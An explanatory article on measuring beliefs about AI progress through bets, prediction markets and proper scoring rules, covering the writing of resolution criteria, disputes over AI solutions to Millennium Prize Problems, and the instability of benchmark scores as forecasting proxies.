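# Using bets and forecasts to measure beliefs about AI progress

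## How a bet or a score can reveal a belief

Researchers can find out how likely people think an event is through bets, prediction markets, scored forecasts and the study of choices that require a sacrifice. Statisticians, economists and philosophers developed most of these methods in the twentieth century for weather forecasting, laboratory experiments and the theory of rational decision. Researchers and forecasters now apply them to artificial intelligence, where informed people disagree widely about what will happen and when.

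Few people who make predictions about AI lose anything if they are wrong. A developer who predicts human-level systems within three years may attract investors and staff by saying so, and a critic who predicts that the industry will collapse may gain readers. An academic who answers a survey spends the same ten minutes whatever number she writes down. They may all be sincere, but an outsider cannot tell from their words whether they are, or how confident they are, because "likely" can mean 55 percent to one person and 95 percent to another.

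A *credence* is how probable a person thinks a claim is, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. *Elicitation* is any procedure for getting a person to disclose a credence. A person's *stated belief* is what they say they think, and their *revealed belief* is what their choices imply they think when they have something to lose. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often such events happen. For example, about seven in ten of the claims to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives 0.7 come true. Someone can sincerely hold a credence and still be badly calibrated, and only a long record of settled questions will show this.

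### From odds to probabilities

Suppose a person risks L dollars to win W dollars if some event happens. If her credence in the event is p, her expected gain is pW − (1 − p)L, and this comes to zero when

p = L / (L + W).

That fraction is the *implied probability* of the bet, the probability at which it would break even on average. Bookmakers write odds in several notations. Odds of "3 to 1 against" mean a win of $3 for every $1 at risk, so the implied probability is 1/4. Decimal odds give the total returned per dollar bet, including the stake, and the implied probability is one divided by the odds, so 4.00 also means 1/4. American odds of +300 (win $300 on $100) mean 1/4 too, while −150 (risk $150 to win $100) means 0.6. If a contract pays a dollar, its price in dollars is the implied probability, so a price of 25 cents means 1/4. Bookmakers set their odds so that the implied probabilities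 of all outcomes add up to more than 1, and each must be divided by the total to get probabilities that add up to 1.

A single accepted bet only puts a bound on someone's credence. If Ann risks $25 to win $75 on an AI system passing some test by December, her credence is presumably at least 0.25, but it could be 0.3 or 0.95. Bob, who takes the other side, presumably has a credence of at most 0.25. To measure Ann's credence more precisely, someone has to find the odds at which she would stop accepting the bet.

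### The betting interpretation and the Dutch book

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in his 1926 essay "Truth and Probability", and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in 1937, based a theory of belief on the highest price a person would pay for a bet. Take a bet that pays $1 if a claim is true and nothing otherwise. To a person with credence x in the claim, its expected payoff is x × $1 + (1 − x) × $0, or x dollars. The most she would pay for the bet, in dollars, therefore equals her credence. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this procedure to weighing. We can't read the weight of a lump of iron off the iron itself, so we balance it against standard weights. The dollar is the standard weight, and the point of balance is the price at which the person is indifferent between buying the bet and selling it.

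Ramsey also observed that if a person's credences break the laws of probability, a bookmaker can arrange a set of bets that each look fair to her but together lose her money whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set a Dutch book. Suppose Carla has a credence of 0.4 that company A will hold the top place on some benchmark at the end of the year, 0.2 that company B will, and 0.5 that one or the other will. Only one company can hold the place, so the third figure should be 0.6. A bookmaker sells her a $1 bet on A for 40 cents and a $1 bet on B for 20 cents, then buys a $1 bet on "A or B" from her for 50 cents. She loses 10 cents whatever happens, because if either company wins, she collects $1 on one bet and pays out $1 on another.

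| Who is top | Carla's two purchases | Carla's sale | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1.00 − $0.60 = +$0.40 | $0.50 − $1.00 = −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| B | $1.00 − $0.60 = +$0.40 | $0.50 − $1.00 = −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Neither | −$0.60 | +$0.50 | −$0.10 |

Under the general Dutch book theorem, if someone's degrees of belief violate any of the probability axioms, there is a set of bets that they would consider fair but that guarantees them a loss. Lehman and Kemeny independently proved the converse in 1955, showing that no such set exists against someone who satisfies the axioms, provided the kinds of bet allowed are restricted.

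Philosophers disagree about what follows from the theorem. Carla can decline to bet, and she may never meet a bookmaker who would exploit her. If she met one who reversed every transaction, she would be certain to make ten cents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Dutch Book Arguments* grants all of this and concludes that the threat of losing money cannot be what is wrong with incoherent credences. The better reading, which has support in Ramsey's own text, treats the Dutch book as a symptom of a defect in how Carla evaluates her options, one she has whether or not anyone exploits it. She puts one value on a bet on "A or B" when it comes as a single ticket and another when it comes as two, so her choices depend on how the offer is worded.

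The argument is of modest use in measuring beliefs about AI, because it can show that someone's answers are inconsistent. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.3 to a development by the end of 2028 and 0.25 to the same development by the end of 2030 has made a mistake, which is clear without any knowledge of AI. The argument cannot test accuracy, because a person can be perfectly coherent and wildly wrong. It also assumes that betting prices measure credences, and most of the serious objections are to that assumption.

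### Why a bet can misstate a belief

In "What Are Degrees of Belief?" (2007), Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek deny that degrees of belief can be defined by bets, or by preferences of any kind. They imagine a Zen monk so detached that he prefers nothing to anything else. He will not bet at any price, yet he may well be more confident of one thing than of another. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that degree of belief is a basic concept, which we should not try to reduce to behaviour. This seems right about definition, but it is less of a problem for measurement. A thermometer does not define temperature either, but it is useful as long as we know when its readings are wrong. Most of the people whose views on AI are of interest want money or reputation, so the question is how far their other wants distort what their bets show about their beliefs.

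Offering someone a bet can distort the measurement of her belief. Schwarz is confident that he will buy no bets today, but he would be foolish to pay 90 cents for a bet that pays a dollar if he buys none, because buying it would make him lose. Rabinowicz and Eriksson generalise the point in *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*: whether someone accepts a bet depends on her credence once she faces the offer, which may differ from her credence now. In a bet about AI, if an employee of a leading laboratory offers an outsider generous odds against some capability appearing this year, the outsider should wonder what the employee has seen. Her refusal may show only that she thinks the employee is well informed. An employee who can hasten or delay the result could also win the bet by doing so.

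A second distortion is *risk aversion*, the preference for a sure sum over a gamble with the same average payoff. It arises because an extra dollar usually matters less to a person the more she already has. Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century that the value of wealth grows as its logarithm, and his model can be used to calculate how far the price someone will pay for a bet departs from her credence. Suppose a person owns $1,000 and has a credence of exactly 0.5 in some event. She will pay at most about $382 for a bet that pays $1,000 if the event happens, so an observer who infers her credence from the price will put it at 0.38. If the bet pays only $10, she will pay up to about $4.99, and the observer will put her credence at 0.499.

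Small stakes largely prevent people's attitudes to risk from affecting their bets, and de Finetti recommended them. But Ramsey had already noticed that people have a "reluctance to bother with trifles", and someone who doesn't care about winning $5 won't think carefully about her beliefs to win it. A middle range of stakes may hold people's attention without bringing in their attitudes to risk, though that range will differ from person to person. Real bets also tie up money until they settle and depend on the loser paying.

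The most troublesome objection for bets about AI is that money may be worth more in some outcomes than in others, which economists call *state-dependent utility*. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, describes an expert on the politics of a remote country who believes that a certain candidate will win. She thinks his victory would be such a disaster that she would not care how much money she had afterwards, so she will pay nothing for a bet on it. Anyone who inferred her belief from her bets would conclude that she expects him to lose.

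The size of the error is easy to work out for small bets. Let a dollar be worth v to a person if the event happens and 1 if it does not. She pays q for a bet that returns $1, so with credence p she breaks even when p × v × (1 − q) = (1 − p) × q, which gives

q = pv / (pv + 1 − p).

People who assign the same probability to advanced AI can pay very different prices for a bet that pays $1 if it arrives, because they may expect a dollar to be worth more or less to them in that case. Suppose a bettor thinks the probability is 0.5 (p = 0.5). If she expects a dollar to be worth the same to her whether or not advanced AI arrives (v = 1), she pays $0.50, which matches her probability. If she expects AI to make everyone rich, so that a dollar will be worth half as much to her, she pays only $0.33. If she expects it to take her job, so that a dollar will be worth twice as much, she pays $0.67. If she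 expects it to kill her, the dollar will be worth nothing to her (v = 0), so she pays nothing, whatever probability she assigns.

Small stakes do not help here, because v does not depend on the stake, and large stakes can make the problem worse. Baccelli gives the example of a surgeon, Mr. Smith, whose wife is about to have an operation that he thinks has an even chance of success. In one version, he would become more cautious if she died. Money is worth its face value to him if she lives, but only the square root of its face value if she dies. He could bet on the operation failing (probability 0.5) or on something that can happen only if it succeeds (probability 0.1). With a $100 prize, the second bet is worth more to him (10 units against 5), but with a $9 prize, the first is worth more (1.5 against 0.9). His beliefs are definite and do not change, but which bet he prefers depends on the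 size of the prize.

Baccelli points out that de Finetti's method works only for people who are neutral about risk. The later theory of Leonard Savage, the American statistician who built on Ramsey and de Finetti, allows any attitude to risk as long as it is the same in every outcome. Rationality requires neither condition. Baccelli argues that a complete solution needs information that actual choices can't provide, such as what the person would prefer under hypothetical circumstances. A cruder, practical remedy is to ask only about events that leave the value of money roughly unchanged, such as a benchmark score next spring. That rules out human extinction, and the questions that remain are often not the ones people most want answered.

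### Scores that reward honesty

Unlike a bet, a scoring rule doesn't need anyone to take the other side. The forecaster states a probability, and once the outcome is known, a formula turns the two into a penalty or a reward. The formula has to be chosen with care, because some simple formulas reward exaggeration. Suppose the penalty is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. Someone with a credence of 0.7 who reports 0.7 then expects a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. If she reports 1, she expects a penalty of only 0.3.

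A *proper scoring rule* is one under which stating one's true credence gives the best expected score. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other report does equally well. The most familiar example takes its name from the American meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. The *Brier score* is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, and lower is better. To see that it rewards honesty, let p be the forecaster's credence and r the number she reports. Her expected penalty is

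p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = p − 2pr + r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term, p(1 − p), does not depend on what she reports. The first is never negative and is zero only when r = p, so her best report is her true credence. If her credence is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21. Reporting 0.9 or hedging down to 0.5 adds 0.2², which raises the expected penalty to 0.25.

The proof also shows that small errors lose a forecaster very little, because the expected penalty for a false report grows with the square of the error. A forecaster who believes 0.7 and says 0.6 expects to lose a hundredth of a point. The rule therefore gives her a reason to be honest but little incentive to work out her probability to the second digit.

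The *logarithmic score* gives a penalty of −ln(r) if the event happens and −ln(1 − r) if it does not, where ln is the natural logarithm. It is also strictly proper. The expected penalty is −p ln(r) − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and setting its slope to zero gives p/r = (1 − p)/(1 − r), whose only solution is r = p. For a credence of 0.7, the expected penalty is 0.61 for reporting 0.7 and 0.76 for reporting 0.9. The two rules are similar in the middle of the scale but differ near 0 and 1, for example in the penalties they give when an event the forecaster thought unlikely happens.

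| Forecast | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

If an unlikely event happens, the Brier score penalises a forecaster who gave it a 0.1 percent chance hardly more than one who gave it 1 percent. The logarithmic score adds 2.3 points to the penalty for each tenfold reduction in the probability, and the penalty for a forecast of zero is infinite. Which rule is better depends on the purpose. The logarithmic score is better for distinguishing a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe from a 0.1 percent chance, but one rash zero can ruin an otherwise excellent record, so organisers who use it would do well to forbid forecasts of exactly 0 and 1.

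The general theory predates its use on AI by half a century. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), McCarthy characterised proper scoring rules for finite sets of outcomes in 1956, and in the 1970s Murphy and Winkler developed them for assessing forecasts and Savage made them a foundation for subjective probability.

The proof assumed that the forecaster wants the best score on average. If an organiser converts scores into dollars, risk aversion can again distort the report. Under the Brier score, a report of 0.5 earns a penalty of 0.25 whatever happens, so a cautious person who believes 0.7 can reduce her risk by reporting a number closer to 0.5. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *Eliciting beliefs by paying in chance*, note that scoring rules often assume that the expert is risk-neutral or that the investigator knows her attitude to risk. They propose rewarding a better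 score with a larger chance of winning a fixed prize, rather than with more money.

### The matching method

The matching method applies the same idea more directly, and people who struggle with formulas can follow it. *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy 2020) presents it as a list of a hundred questions. In each, the participant chooses between $20 if the event happens and a known chance of $20. The known chance is 1 percent in the first question, 2 percent in the second, and so on up to 100. At the end, the experimenter draws one question at random and gives her whatever she chose on it. She will prefer the event at the top of the list and the known chance at the bottom, so she can just name the row where she switches rather than answer all hundred questions, and the known chance in that row is her credence.

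Suppose her credence is 0.7 and she claims to switch at 90. On rows 71 to 89, she then gets a ticket that she thinks has a 70 percent chance of winning, instead of tickets with a 71 to 89 percent chance. On every other row the lie changes nothing, so lying can only hurt her. Healy shows that this argument doesn't require an elaborate theory of rational choice, only that she avoid options that are worse than another whichever row comes up. The random draw also removes the worry about what an offer reveals, because the row isn't chosen by someone who might have inside information.

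Risk aversion doesn't affect her choice because both options in every question pay either $20 or nothing. If $20 is worth u more to her than nothing, the option that pays on the event is worth 0.7 × u and the option with the known chance is worth k × u, so she compares 0.7 with k whether u is large or small. In an ordinary bet, she compares a certain price with an uncertain prize, so the curve of her utility for money also affects her choice.

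Some of the earlier trouble remains. If a dollar is worth half as much to her when the event happens, the $20 tied to the event always loses half its value, while the $20 from the known chance loses half only if the event happens. As with the small bet, someone with a credence of 0.5 therefore switches at a known chance of 33 percent. Kadane and Winkler, in *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*, make the general point that an expert's report can depend on her other stakes in the event, apart from what the investigator pays her, under both lotteries and scoring rules. An engineer with shares in an AI company would already be richer if its next model succeeded, and might therefore value a further prize less in that case. Healy adds that some people dislike unknown chances as such. They may prefer a known 60 percent chance of the prize to a prize tied to an event they would, if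 pressed, give a probability of 0.7.

The method also needs an event that the experimenter can observe, and verify to the participant, before the session ends. Healy knows of no strictly truthful way to elicit beliefs about events that nobody can check, and suspects that none exists. This requirement severely limits the method's use for claims about AI in 2045, which nobody can check during the session.

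Laboratory evidence on how people behave is fairly encouraging. In an experiment that Healy reports, Holt and Smith (2016) gave participants a signal and compared their stated probabilities with the ones that the signal warranted. The list came closest, followed by a version with a single randomly drawn probability and then by a quadratic score paid in chances. But Brown and Healy (2018) found that participants answered untruthfully when they saw the whole list on one screen, and truthfully when the rows came one at a time in random order. The errors in that experiment happened to average out. Some participants also do not understand the logic of the method. Hao and Houser, in *Belief elicitation in the presence of naïve respondents*, found that when a group has enough such participants, a "clock" version gets more accurate answers than a version in which people simply declare a number. All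 these experiments test only whether people report the belief they have, so they cannot show whether a belief about AI is any good.

### Four instruments compared

Four methods recur in work on beliefs about AI: private bets, scored forecasts, *prediction markets*, and observing choices that people make for their own reasons, such as how much to save or which career to enter. A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens.

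| Instrument | What it measures | Whose belief |
|---|---|---|
| Private bet | Whether a credence lies above or below the implied probability of the agreed terms | The two people who bet, one on each side |
| Prediction market | The price at which buying and selling balance | No one person's; roughly a blend of the traders' beliefs, in which those who stake more count for more |
| Scored forecast | A single number for the credence, in so far as the forecaster cares about the score | The forecaster's |
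| Observed choice | The probability at which the choice would break even, given an assumption about what the chooser wants | The saver's, worker's or firm's |

A person's bets and forecasts can imply different probabilities even when her belief hasn't changed. Suppose a researcher gives a transformative development a 50% chance of happening, and expects a dollar to be worth half as much to her if it does. If she cares equally about her forecasting record in either case, she will report 50% when her forecast is graded by a scoring rule. But she will pay no more than 33 cents for a small bet that returns a dollar if the development happens. If a market prices that bet at 40 cents, she will sell it, even though she thinks the development is more likely than the price implies.

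## Turning a claim about AI into a question that can be settled

Nobody can pay out a bet or score a forecast until it is clear whether the event happened, and most claims about AI leave that open. *Resolution criteria* are the written rules for settling a question or bet. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) use "proto-question" to mean a question whose general meaning is clear but which is too vague to settle objectively. Their system of AI agents turned 14,073 proto-questions into full questions, then removed duplicates and any that its checks found ambiguous, poor or hard to settle, leaving 1,499. People also find it hard to write questions that can be settled. Bosse and colleagues estimate that the forecasting website Metaculus has had to annul about 8 percent of its questions.

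The writer of a question first picks the claim in dispute and looks for an observable outcome about which the two sides make different predictions. She then sets a threshold, a date, a source and a judge, and says what happens if the source disappears. Last, she tests the wording against possible outcomes that would be hard to settle.

### Finding what the two sides disagree about

Suppose Ann says that AI will soon do original mathematics and Bob says it won't. If "original" means proving something nobody has proved before, AI has already done it, and they have nothing left to bet on. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how AI agents settled one of them in September 2026 by proving that the standard equations of fluid flow can break down, with speeds that grow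 without limit. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, produced with the company's model Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the proof has been verified by the community around Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof.

If Bob still denies that AI does original mathematics, he must mean something else. He explains that AI answers questions people pose, using concepts people invented, and that he doesn't expect it to invent concepts that mathematicians go on to use. Ann does. They should bet on this claim instead of the one they began with.

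Next they need an observable outcome that they predict differently. Both expect AI to set new records on mathematics benchmarks, so a bet on those would reveal little about their disagreement. They differ on whether leading journals will publish theorems that use concepts an AI system introduced.

Simple arithmetic shows how much an observable can reveal. Let a be Ann's credence in the disputed claim and b be Bob's. Suppose they agree that the observable has probability s if the claim is true and t if it is false. Ann's credence in the observable is then as + (1 − a)t, Bob's is bs + (1 − b)t, and the gap between them is

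(a − b)(s − t).

Suppose Ann's credence in the claim is 0.8 and Bob's is 0.2. A new benchmark record has a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false, so Ann expects it with probability 0.88 and Bob with probability 0.82. If a contract costs 85 cents and pays a dollar if the record is set, Ann expects to gain 3 cents by buying it and Bob expects to gain 3 cents by selling it. If the journal papers have a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false, Ann expects them with probability 0.76 and Bob with probability 0.34, and at a price of 55 cents each expects to gain 21 cents. The papers would also be stronger evidence for the claim. Bob's credence in it should rise from 0.20 to only 0.22 after a benchmark record, but to 0.53 after the papers.

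### Fixing the threshold, date, source and judge

A single paper could be an oddity, so Ann and Bob set the threshold at five. Mathematics journals can take a year or more to publish a paper, so a deadline in 2027 would mostly test how fast the journals are. Ann and Bob choose 31 December 2029 instead. They agree to use the websites of four leading journals as the source. The judge will be a mathematician they both trust who has no money on the result.

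The source used to settle a question should be one that nobody with a stake in the outcome can alter. *Mantic Monday*, a column on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, gives an example of the risk. Traders on the prediction market Polymarket bet on whether Russian forces would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, and the rules relied on maps from a well-regarded research institute. A few hours before settlement, the institute's map falsely showed the town as captured. Polymarket settled the question as YES, and the false advance then disappeared from the map. The institute said the change was unapproved and fired a member of staff.

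A bet that Alexander made himself shows why a judge is needed. In June 2022 he bet a reader called Vitor $100 that image generators would learn to compose a scene correctly by June 2025. The systems of the time could draw a raven, a key and a woman in a library, but could not reliably put the raven on her shoulder and the key in its mouth. The two agreed on five prompts of this kind, with ten images for each. Alexander would win if at least one image was correct "in every particular" for at least three of the prompts. If they disagreed, the writer Gwern Branwen would decide.

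Three months later Alexander announced on his blog that he had won, with pictures from Google's Imagen model. Imagen's rules did not allow pictures of people, so he had used robots instead. Many readers replied that the pictures had details wrong. The data-labelling company Surge AI had its workers assess the pictures, and the workers agreed with the critics. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait for the end date. By mid-2025 OpenAI's GPT-4o could draw the scenes. Branwen ruled that Alexander had won, and Alexander announced the result in July.

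Few bets about AI have had better terms, yet someone still had to judge by eye what counted as "correct in every particular". Alexander's mistake in 2022 was to change a term on his own and then decide for himself whether he had won. The fixed date and the named judge gave the two men a way to settle the quarrel. Public markets face the same problem of interpreting terms, but with thousands of strangers. According to Astral Codex Ten, a staff member at the prediction market Kalshi decides whether an event meets the rules, while Polymarket relies on a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency, who lose money if they vote with the losing side. Kalshi has no formal system for resolving disputes, as interest.co.nz points out.

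### Planning for a source that disappears

Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest ran a survey asking people to forecast various measures of AI for the end of that year. One was OpenAI's risk rating of its models for persuasion, meaning their power to change people's beliefs. At the time, OpenAI rated persuasion on a scale from low to critical, along with dangers such as cyberattacks. In April 2025 it revised the scheme and dropped persuasion, saying it would handle that risk through its usage policies and other rules. The organisers could not score the question because there was no rating at the end of the year.

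Such losses are fairly common. When Bosse and colleagues had an expert settle 100 of their questions by hand, the expert annulled three because the data were unavailable. A US government shutdown had stopped data collection for one, and the named sources never published the required figure for the other two.

Organisers can deal with a source that stops publishing in several ways, each with a flaw. They can annul the question, which is simple but can distort the record. If companies tend to stop publishing a rating when it is about to rise, annulment mostly removes questions on which the high forecasts were right. They can use the last published value, but it may be out of date. For persuasion, that value was "medium", given months before the deadline. They can also name a second source in advance, or let the judge estimate what the first would have shown. There is hardly ever a second source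 for a company's opinion of its own products, which is a reason to prefer measures that several organisations could reproduce.

### Trying the wording on awkward outcomes

Ann and Bob now imagine results that would start an argument. A mathematician might ask an AI system for fifty definitions and build a theory on the one that works. Ann would count that. Bob wouldn't, because he thinks choosing the definition is the creative part. They agree that the system must itself have picked out the concept as useful. A historian might find the same concept in a paper from 1974, so they require that no earlier publication contains it. The authors of all five papers might work for the company whose system invented the concept, and Bob had in mind adoption by outsiders. And a paper might appear online in December 2029 and in print the following spring. Their final terms are:

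> Ann wins if, by 31 December 2029, at least five papers have appeared online in the four named journals that each state a theorem using a concept that an AI system introduced and identified as useful. The concept must not appear in any earlier publication. The papers' authors must have had no part in introducing it and must not work for the system's developer. The evidence is the papers and any public record of how the concept arose. If a journal closes, the bet continues with the others. If fewer than three remain, each side takes back its stake. The judge rules on any dispute and follows the evident purpose of these terms where the wording is inadequate.

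### How the Millennium Prize questions fared

Several public questions about AI and the Millennium Prize Problems had detailed rules, but those rules still didn't settle whether the Navier–Stokes proof counted. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires that the system act on its own and that a peer-reviewed mathematics journal publish the proof. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* (on a site where people mostly bet play money) allows people to train and prompt the model, but "no new mathematical insights may be added by people". Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2035?* rules out any human assistance while the AI solves the problem.

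Readers can test these words against OpenAI's account. Its staff launched the effort on 1 September after hearing a rumour that others had solved two of the problems. They gave different versions of each problem to different groups of agents. When one group unexpectedly solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them the Euler solution. They also used OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. The group that found the proof, about 88 hours after the start, had received such guidance.

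This clearly breaks the rule against any assistance. Whether the system was "operating independently" depends on whether the phrase refers to the reasoning or the whole project. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) describes the mathematicians as coordinators who did not contribute as subject experts. But the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper acknowledges mathematicians and AI models working together. A judge could defend either answer under the Metaculus wording.

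The ban on human insights is easier to satisfy, because the ideas that OpenAI's staff passed between groups came from the agents. Quanta Magazine reported that the work relied heavily on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already developed, but a sensible judge would not disqualify a proof for building on existing mathematics.

The dispute over credit raises a harder problem, because no trader could check whether private drafts had shaped the model. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had worked with Alpöge for almost a year on closely related problems, and they had put their drafts into Codex. According to Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the work. In its announcement,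 OpenAI said that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products was unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it could not rule this out. Live Science (September 2026) reported in "Why would you ruin your career?" that OpenAI later said Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced the model. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* adds that OpenAI's method for Navier–Stokes resembled the pair's, while its Euler solution did not. If the drafts had shaped the model, people's insights would have reached the proof through its training, and the 2030 market allows people to curate only publicly available training data.

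The demand for peer review now has another problem. It was presumably meant to exclude wrong proofs, but Lean had checked this one before OpenAI announced it. The 2030 market also accepts an official submission to the Clay Institute, but the institute takes no direct submissions, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026). It considers a prize only after a solution has appeared in a refereed journal or similar outlet, at least two years have passed and mathematicians broadly accept the solution. The only award so far, for the Poincaré conjecture, came more than seven years after Grigori Perelman began posting his proof. The institute has since added that formal verification alone does not satisfy its rules, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026).

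These delays matter because a bet's implied probability is the probability that the judge will settle it in the buyer's favour, which can be well below the probability of the event. Someone in 2025 who was certain that AI would solve a problem by 2029, but gave only even odds that a journal would publish the proof in time, would have paid no more than 50 cents for a contract on the 2030 market. An observer would have mistaken her doubts about journals for doubts about AI. Manifold's *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* uses the date of the peer-reviewed paper, so a proof found in 2026 and published in 2030 would count for the 2030s and 2040s.

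Few of these questions have been settled. Manifold settled *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems* as NO when its June 2025 deadline passed. The question's list of open problems had left out P versus NP and included "the Diophantine Equation", which is not on the Clay Institute's list, but these errors did not affect the result. The Metaculus question was still open in June 2026, with a median forecast of 2035 and a final date of 2070. The Navier–Stokes announcement alone could not settle the Metaculus question or the 2030 market as YES, because there was no journal paper yet.

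Leaving the decision to the Clay Institute would not have removed the ambiguity. Struct's *will a millennium prize problem be solved before the end of 2025* gives the rules of a market that would pay if the institute awarded a prize or otherwise announced that a problem had been solved. *ミレニアム懸賞問題* (2026), from 科学なるほど新聞, the Japanese edition of Naru News, reports that in November 2026 the institute described Navier–Stokes as apparently settled but listed it as "Active", a category separate from "Unsolved". Traders in a 2026 version of that market could have argued over whether this counted as announcing a solution. The prize might also not go to whoever wrote the proof. The mathematics commenter theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a rule that lets the institute include people who did earlier work in an award, and imagines it going to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

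Some question writers anticipated cases that would be hard to judge. Manifold's *OpenAI discovers the first proof of the Riemann Hypothesis before 2027?* accepts a proof, a disproof or a demonstration that the hypothesis is undecidable. It uses the date of public release to determine who was first, and it allows more time if a proof's validity is uncertain. Alpöge's announcement is easy to judge under those rules. In contrast, a trader on Manifold's *Will Artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2050?* asked whether a human solution with significant help from AI would count. Roughly the same question now applies to the Riemann proof.

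### Precise questions and important ones

Prediction-market traders use the crude term "rulescuck" for someone who predicts an event correctly but loses because of how the market's rules are worded, and Astral Codex Ten collects examples. Kalshi ran a market on how many people had watched the 2025 Oscars, to be settled by the figure in a major news source. The *New York Times* published a number within minutes and a higher one the next day. Kalshi used the first, so the traders who had been right about the audience lost. In January 2026, American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, but Polymarket ruled that no invasion had taken place because it had defined an invasion as an offensive meant to establish control over territory.

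A reader who sees only the final result of such a market would misjudge who understood events. Adding more rules helps, but nobody can list every outcome in advance, and each rule can pull the question further from what people care about. Astral Codex Ten also lists questions that important disagreements depend on, such as whether AI will be misaligned and whether scaling up present methods will lead to human-level systems. Some of these are too distant or too hard to settle for a market to handle well.

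An extension of the earlier formula makes it possible to compare the two kinds of loss. Suppose the judge gives the wrong answer with probability e, whichever side is right. The gap between Ann's and Bob's credences that the bet will settle as YES is then

(a − b)(s − t)(1 − 2e).

Instead of using journals, they could ask their judge at the end of 2029 whether AI does original mathematics in Bob's sense. This question is the claim itself, so s − t = 1, but the judge may get it wrong.

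| Question | s − t | Judge's error rate | Gap between Ann and Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| New benchmark record | 0.1 | 2% | 0.06 |
| Journal papers | 0.7 | 2% | 0.40 |
| The claim itself, put to the judge | 1 | 20% | 0.36 |

The loose question separates Ann from Bob six times as well as the benchmark question, even with a judge who is wrong one time in five. People who write questions about AI may therefore worry too much about disputes and too little about relevance. The calculation assumes that the judge's errors favour neither side and that both bettors believe this. If each suspects that the judge favours the other, they won't bet. When no judge could do better than a coin toss, as may be true of whether a given system is misaligned, e is 0.5 and the gap between Ann and Bob disappears. The only option then is a good proxy like the journal papers, and using several is safer than relying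 on one.

### Benchmarks as a measure of progress

Benchmark scores are the most common proxies because they are public, numerical and quick to arrive, but they are less stable than they look. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) audited the public evidence on 62 selected AI systems up to 12 August 2026. Costa argues that a score depends on the test version, prompts, tools, computing budget and grading method as well as the model, so it can change even when the model stays the same.

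One example is the *time horizon*, the length of task an AI model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The evaluation organisation METR publishes the best-known series, which uses a 50 percent success rate, and has revised its test. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured on both versions and found a slope of 1.206 on a logarithmic scale. On this relationship, a model with twice another's horizon on the old version has about 2.3 times its horizon on the new one (2 to the power 1.206). Progress that doubled the horizon every six months on the old test would therefore double it every five months on the new one, for the same models. Anyone who joins the two series without adjusting for this could mistake the change of test for faster progress.

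The estimate is rough, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.39, and the choice of scale can matter as much as the data. Costa also compared six systems on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope was close to 1 on a log-odds scale, which would mean that the new test shifts every system's score by the same amount on that scale. It was 1.3 in raw percentages and almost 2 on a logarithmic scale. Costa estimates that detecting a 10 percent departure from a uniform shift would require scores from about 23 to 31 systems on both tests.

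Other gaps make it hard to tie scores to their causes. Only seven of the 62 systems had both a public estimate of the computing power used in training and a METR time horizon. Developers had kept training compute secret for most closed systems, and none of the open-weight systems, whose developers publish the model itself, had a METR measurement. METR was also the source of 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the audit. These are not 52 independent confirmations, because any peculiarity in METR's tasks could affect all of them. Costa's sample is not exhaustive, and companies may have much fuller private data.

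Costa does not conclude that forecasting is hopeless, but wants anyone who gives a date to report:

- the exact target and the systems it covers
- the version of the test, and how it relates to earlier versions
- the model's tools, computing budget and grader
- the observations that link the supposed cause of progress to the result, and how the forecaster handled missing data
- how far the sources depend on one another
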